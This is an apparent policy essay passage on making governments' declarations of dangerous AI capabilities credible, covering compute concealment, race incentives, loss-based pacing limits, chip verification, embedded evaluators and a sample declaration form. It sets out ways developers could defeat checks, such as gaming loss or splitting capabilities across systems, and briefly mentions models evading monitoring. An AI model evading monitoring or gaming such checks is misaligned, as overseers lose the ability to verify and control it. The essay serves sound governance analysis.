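Satellite photographs do not show what the computers are doing. Cottier and Bye relied on Huawei's own documents to infer that much of the site is for AI, and its servers can either train models or run them. Even in the United States, the user of a building may be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but marks its likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Nor would a photograph show whether a model in that building had crossed a dangerous capability level.

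A country's computing power is also an imperfect guide to what it can achieve. Brundage points out that a government may use data centres abroad, and that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek used much less hardware than its American competitors. According to AI Frontiers, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had surprised them.

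A state could also try to hide the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a million would draw about 1,300 megawatts. They would be very difficult to conceal at one site, but less so if spread across twenty. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting the computers under the sea would cost so much that only a state intent on concealment would do it.

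Iran had to build a separate plant to enrich uranium in secret, but a government could usually run a secret AI system in a data centre that everybody knows about. Outsiders can therefore check fairly well whether a country has the means to build a leading system, but not whether it has built a dangerous one.

### Reasons to boast

The argument so far assumes that governments want to look weaker than they are. AI companies often want to look stronger than they are, because customers and investors pay for the strongest system. Governments also care about prestige, as India did in 1998. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Barnhart's study of the American and Soviet space programmes, finds that prestige drove the competition and suggests that it may also drive competition between the United States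 and China.

This pressure will produce many claims about ability, but it may not produce many declarations of danger. A company can announce a record score in programming and add that its model remains below the threshold for cyberattack, and both statements help its business. They conflict only when the skill that sells the model is also the hazard, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Because outsiders cannot easily check these claims, companies can exaggerate with little risk, which makes a true warning easier to dismiss as advertising.

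Boasting may also make a rival hurry. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. In the model, a country is more likely to accelerate when the advantage of finishing first outweighs the danger it perceives.

To see why, suppose that finishing first is worth 10 points and finishing second is worth 4. Each country has an even chance of winning if both choose the same pace, and one that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance. Accelerating therefore raises a country's chance by 25 percentage points whatever the other does. That is worth a quarter of the 6-point difference, or 1.5 points. If the added risk lowers a country's expected score by less than that, both accelerate, and each takes on the risk without improving its chance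 of winning. Suppose one government then boasts of what AI has done for its army, and the other raises its estimate of first place to 14 points. Accelerating is now worth 2.5 points to the second government, so it will accept more risk to do it. A truthful declaration could have the same effect, which gives a leader another reason to say little.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the long, murky period before artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which she means a system that can reason and plan across many fields. During that period, states cannot judge one another's abilities or intentions and may assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a quicker race could be safer if governments could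 follow each other's progress through published tests, the scale of computing and disclosures about models.

So her case for speed depends on a degree of openness that governments may not provide. She accepts that a transparent state could lose out to a secretive one, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. The Cold War example is also less helpful than it looks, because better information about Soviet capabilities did not show what Khrushchev would do. By late 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared, but the Cuban crisis still came a year later.

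Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in its published policies that it might relax its safeguards if others did. He also fears that a government could attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. A faster race would leave it less time to find out whether that was true.

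Brundage has the stronger argument about speed. A faster race might shorten the uncertain period, but it would also leave testers less time with each system, so governments would know less about what they were declaring. Kreps's fear of miscalculation is still a good reason to want declarations. Both favour letting rivals see more of each other's work, but neither has shown that rivals would agree to it.

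### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Klyman and Piliero think AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. The same model can help a chemist find a drug or a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no setting allows one use while blocking the other. Private companies lead the field. Once a developer publishes a model, governments can do very little to stop its spread. Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more effort into rules for how states behave, such as the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, than into controlling the technology.

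They exaggerate the contrast when they describe reprocessing plutonium as a step with no peaceful purpose. Japan has spent decades reprocessing spent fuel for its reactors. Their point about the spread of software is stronger. Israel has kept its bomb unacknowledged for more than half a century, but an AI company's advantage may last only until competitors catch up, and models about one generation old are often free to download. A government may therefore need to keep quiet for only a few months, which is easier than keeping a secret for decades but brings a smaller reward.

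Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to examine economic secrets as well as military ones. A government with nothing dangerous to hide might therefore still refuse inspections to protect its economic secrets.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that researchers can also learn from the differences, such as by discovering that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The methods of checking nuclear declarations transfer poorly to AI because they rely on measuring material. The incentives transfer better, since governments are reluctant to tell the truth when it would hurt them, whether the declaration concerns nuclear material or AI.

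### Four predictions

A country in the lead will probably let its companies announce dangerous capabilities around the time they release a system, because users would soon notice them anyway. It will say much less about systems that it or its companies use internally. It will say least about any that can do AI research unaided, because these would alarm a rival most and give it the strongest reason to speed up. If a leading government voluntarily announced such a system months before outsiders had heard of it, the case for expecting concealment would be much weaker.

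A country close behind the leader will advertise how closely it matches the leader on ordinary tests but avoid saying whether its AI has reached a dangerous level. It wants customers and prestige, but doesn't want to give the leader grounds for tighter export controls. Volpe's work on nuclear latency suggests it would become quieter if it overtook the leader. Its companies may still reveal the lead. If they have regularly published their models and suddenly withhold the best one, foreign governments will suspect that the country has pulled ahead, although the reason could simply be commercial.

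A state that faces a heavy penalty for crossing a defined threshold will, like Pakistan, go as far as the wording allows and describe its position in terms that are narrowly true. Its AI companies might split a dangerous capability between two systems, neither of which reaches the threshold alone. A state is more likely to be candid after it has been penalised. In 1992, after Pakistan had lost American aid, its foreign secretary told the Washington Post that the country had the components for a nuclear device.

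A government that knows less than its companies do about their AI capabilities will mostly issue denials it believes are true. Its first accurate statement will probably follow a company's announcement or an incident like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Many governments, including those of leading countries, are likely to be in this position because few governments build advanced systems themselves. They could reduce the problem by questioning companies early, but officials may be slow to ask if they would have to act on the answer.

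## Designs that would make an AI declaration more believable

A government that announces that no AI system in its country has crossed a dangerous capability level is asking its rivals to trust its word. They would have more reason to believe the claim if the government also supplied the facts behind it, used a definition they had already accepted, and let someone else verify it.

### Facts in place of a status word

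Under nuclear safeguards, states declare their facilities and how much nuclear material they have, not how close they are to a bomb. An AI declaration could likewise list a country's computing power, its developers' large training runs and the results of their tests. Inspectors could compare each entry with chip purchases, electricity records and the other entries, so a government that falsified one entry would usually have to falsify several.

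Cotra complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or disprove. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things: the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Rival governments would probably care most about the first.

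Computing power is the easiest of these entries to check, but it may be a worse guide to danger than lawmakers assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the state of the art, yet California's law applies only above that figure. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

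In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to build a dangerous system. Another contributor replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Even so, a declaration that listed only computing power could miss a dangerous system, so it would also need test results.

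### A line agreed in advance

Israel could keep its promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons because nobody had settled what the word meant. To avoid the same ambiguity with AI, governments would have to define the capability threshold before any system came near it, by agreeing on the test, the tools and the number of attempts allowed. A country that already had a system near the threshold would know which definition suited it.

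On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure does not depend on words such as "significantly". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

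Suppose a model has to fill two gaps in a text. It gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one gap and 1/8 in the other. Multiplying these gives 1/16, whose square root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in both gaps would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

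OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI, has examined the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that pace a developer would pass through Pachocki's range in about seven weeks, so even a small measurement error would matter.

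Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare because their models split text into fragments, called tokens, in different ways. Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If a model predicts a whole word as one token with a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. If it predicts the same word as two tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, the word's overall probability is still 1/4, but the perplexity per token is 2. A shared limit would need to score models per character on the same text.

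### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. The loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems.

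Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

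A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also expects a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

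His remaining objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the crude example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and his co-authors still support a limit if a reasonable third party rules on disputes, and note that Pachocki does not say who would do this.

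A limit on loss would probably slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. The result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what a rival government fears, but they are harder to define than loss. A declaration could usefully include loss, but loss is a poor definition of danger because even Pachocki cannot say which abilities will appear at the loss figure he chose.

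### Duties and help in place of punishment

American law threatened Pakistan with the loss of aid, which gave both governments a reason to keep Pakistan's nuclear status vague. An AI agreement could instead attach both duties and benefits to a declaration. A government that declared a system able to break into defended networks might have to protect the system's files from theft and warn software makers about the flaws it had found. In return, other governments might share defensive tools and promise not to impose new trade restrictions.

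Some of the duties under discussion are fairly mild. Faisal reports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers wait a set number of days before using a more advanced internal model for AI research. A company can plan around a fixed wait much more easily than around an export ban with no end date.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a larger reward, which is greater access to advanced chips. The United States restricts sales of these chips to whole countries. If it could verify how buyers used them, it might allow more sales while still blocking the military uses it fears.

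This design depends on the other side keeping its promises, and Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that Washington would. Offering help also rewards a country for reaching the capability threshold, so a government might exaggerate its progress to get it. Governments could add the duties in small steps as capability rises, so that developers gain less by stopping just short of a threshold.

### Inspecting the computers

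Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency. Under a similar arrangement, AI rivals would have to inspect each other's data centres without exposing the models inside to theft.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might prove their location by answering signals from servers at known positions. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

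Inspectors would also need to know what the chips had been doing. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose its owner declares work that accounts for 7 million of them, and inspectors confirm this by re-running samples. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the other 200,000 chip-hours allow about 2.9 × 10^23 operations. That is too few for a hidden training run of 10^24 operations, but four such data centres together would have enough. Both governments would have to trust the computers that re-ran the samples, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

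A government could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. To guard against this, a secure part of the chip could run only code that both sides had approved, and confirm that the tested files matched those in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a powerful state. They say most of the methods they describe need years of research, and even an authentic test may not measure what matters.

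Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, much as nuclear inspectors distinguish correctness from completeness. They propose six layers of checks:

- security features inside chips that record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, for comparison with the declared work;
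- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own once fully developed. Governments could begin soon with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, but these may fail if everyone involved is loyal or lies well. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the chip and sensor checks until engineers make substantial progress. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and accept that verifying a limit does not show it is in the right place.

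MIRI's plan is the most ambitious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban would make it illegal to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

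No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the rate used above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access, because tamper-resistant controls on the chips would still be under development.

The treaty sets its main limits in computing operations, so governments would not have to declare a capability. Scher and his co-authors think it would work technically if governments adopted it now. They admit the political will does not exist and better training methods could undermine the treaty. McCandlish's figures suggest those methods are improving quickly.

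### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American companies have given outsiders access without a treaty. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR would have employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. It cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

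OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to OpenAI's post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material.

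In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

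An evaluator's usefulness depends only partly on its formal right to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. A foreign government would have a further reason for doubt, because METR and the companies it assesses are American. Beijing is unlikely to accept its judgement of an American system without seeing the evidence. A joint American and Chinese team would be more convincing, but each company would have to open its offices to a rival state.

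### A completed declaration form

A government could fill in a form like the one below for every system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and for smaller systems that do well on an agreed screening test. It could send the form through the planned US–China channel if the two countries extended that channel to cover capabilities as well as incidents. The example below is invented, and its threshold is again five break-ins on twenty defended test networks.

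| Field | Sample entry | Who signs | What inspectors check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4, with a fingerprint of its files | Developer | Whether the fingerprint matches the files in use | A retrained copy may be more capable |
| Training | 3 × 10^25 operations; loss on a shared text | Developer | Chip-hours, power records and training code | Better methods get more from the same computing |
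| Use | In-house since 3 March | Developer | Access logs and staff interviews | The logs may omit a copy at an intelligence agency |
| Test result | 3 of 20 networks, with a list of tools used | Outside evaluator | A second team repeats the test | Other tools might raise the score |
| Redactions | One, about the training method | Outside evaluator | Whether the result depends on it | Readers cannot judge what is missing |
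| Other systems | None above 10^25 operations | Minister | National chip records and whistleblowers' reports | A hidden or foreign data centre may hold one |
| Status | Line not reached; valid for 90 days | Minister | Whether the score fits the agreed line | The answer does not show how close the system is |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the system's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. Each person signs for what they are in a position to know, so a false entry can be traced to the person who signed it. The minister has to sign that the declaration omits no other system, which makes it harder for officials to avoid asking the companies.

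The sample answer, "not reached", could also be luck. A system that breaks into a quarter of such networks on average would match the agreed rate of five in twenty, yet it would score three or fewer in about 23 per cent of tests. With 200 networks, it would score 30 or fewer, the same proportion, less than once in a thousand tests. A larger test would therefore make a denial much stronger, but someone would have to build and defend 200 networks.

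Ninety days may also be too long for the form to remain valid. At OpenAI's recent pace, loss falls by about 0.04 in that time, twice the width of the range Pachocki singled out. The form should therefore expire as soon as the developer retrains the system or gives it substantially better tools.

Even a form with no false entries could mislead if the developer had split the capability between two systems that each fall below the threshold. An evaluator who tested them separately could honestly sign both forms. The agreement could require developers to submit systems for testing in the combinations they use, but the evaluator would need access to the developers' internal records to find out which combinations those are.
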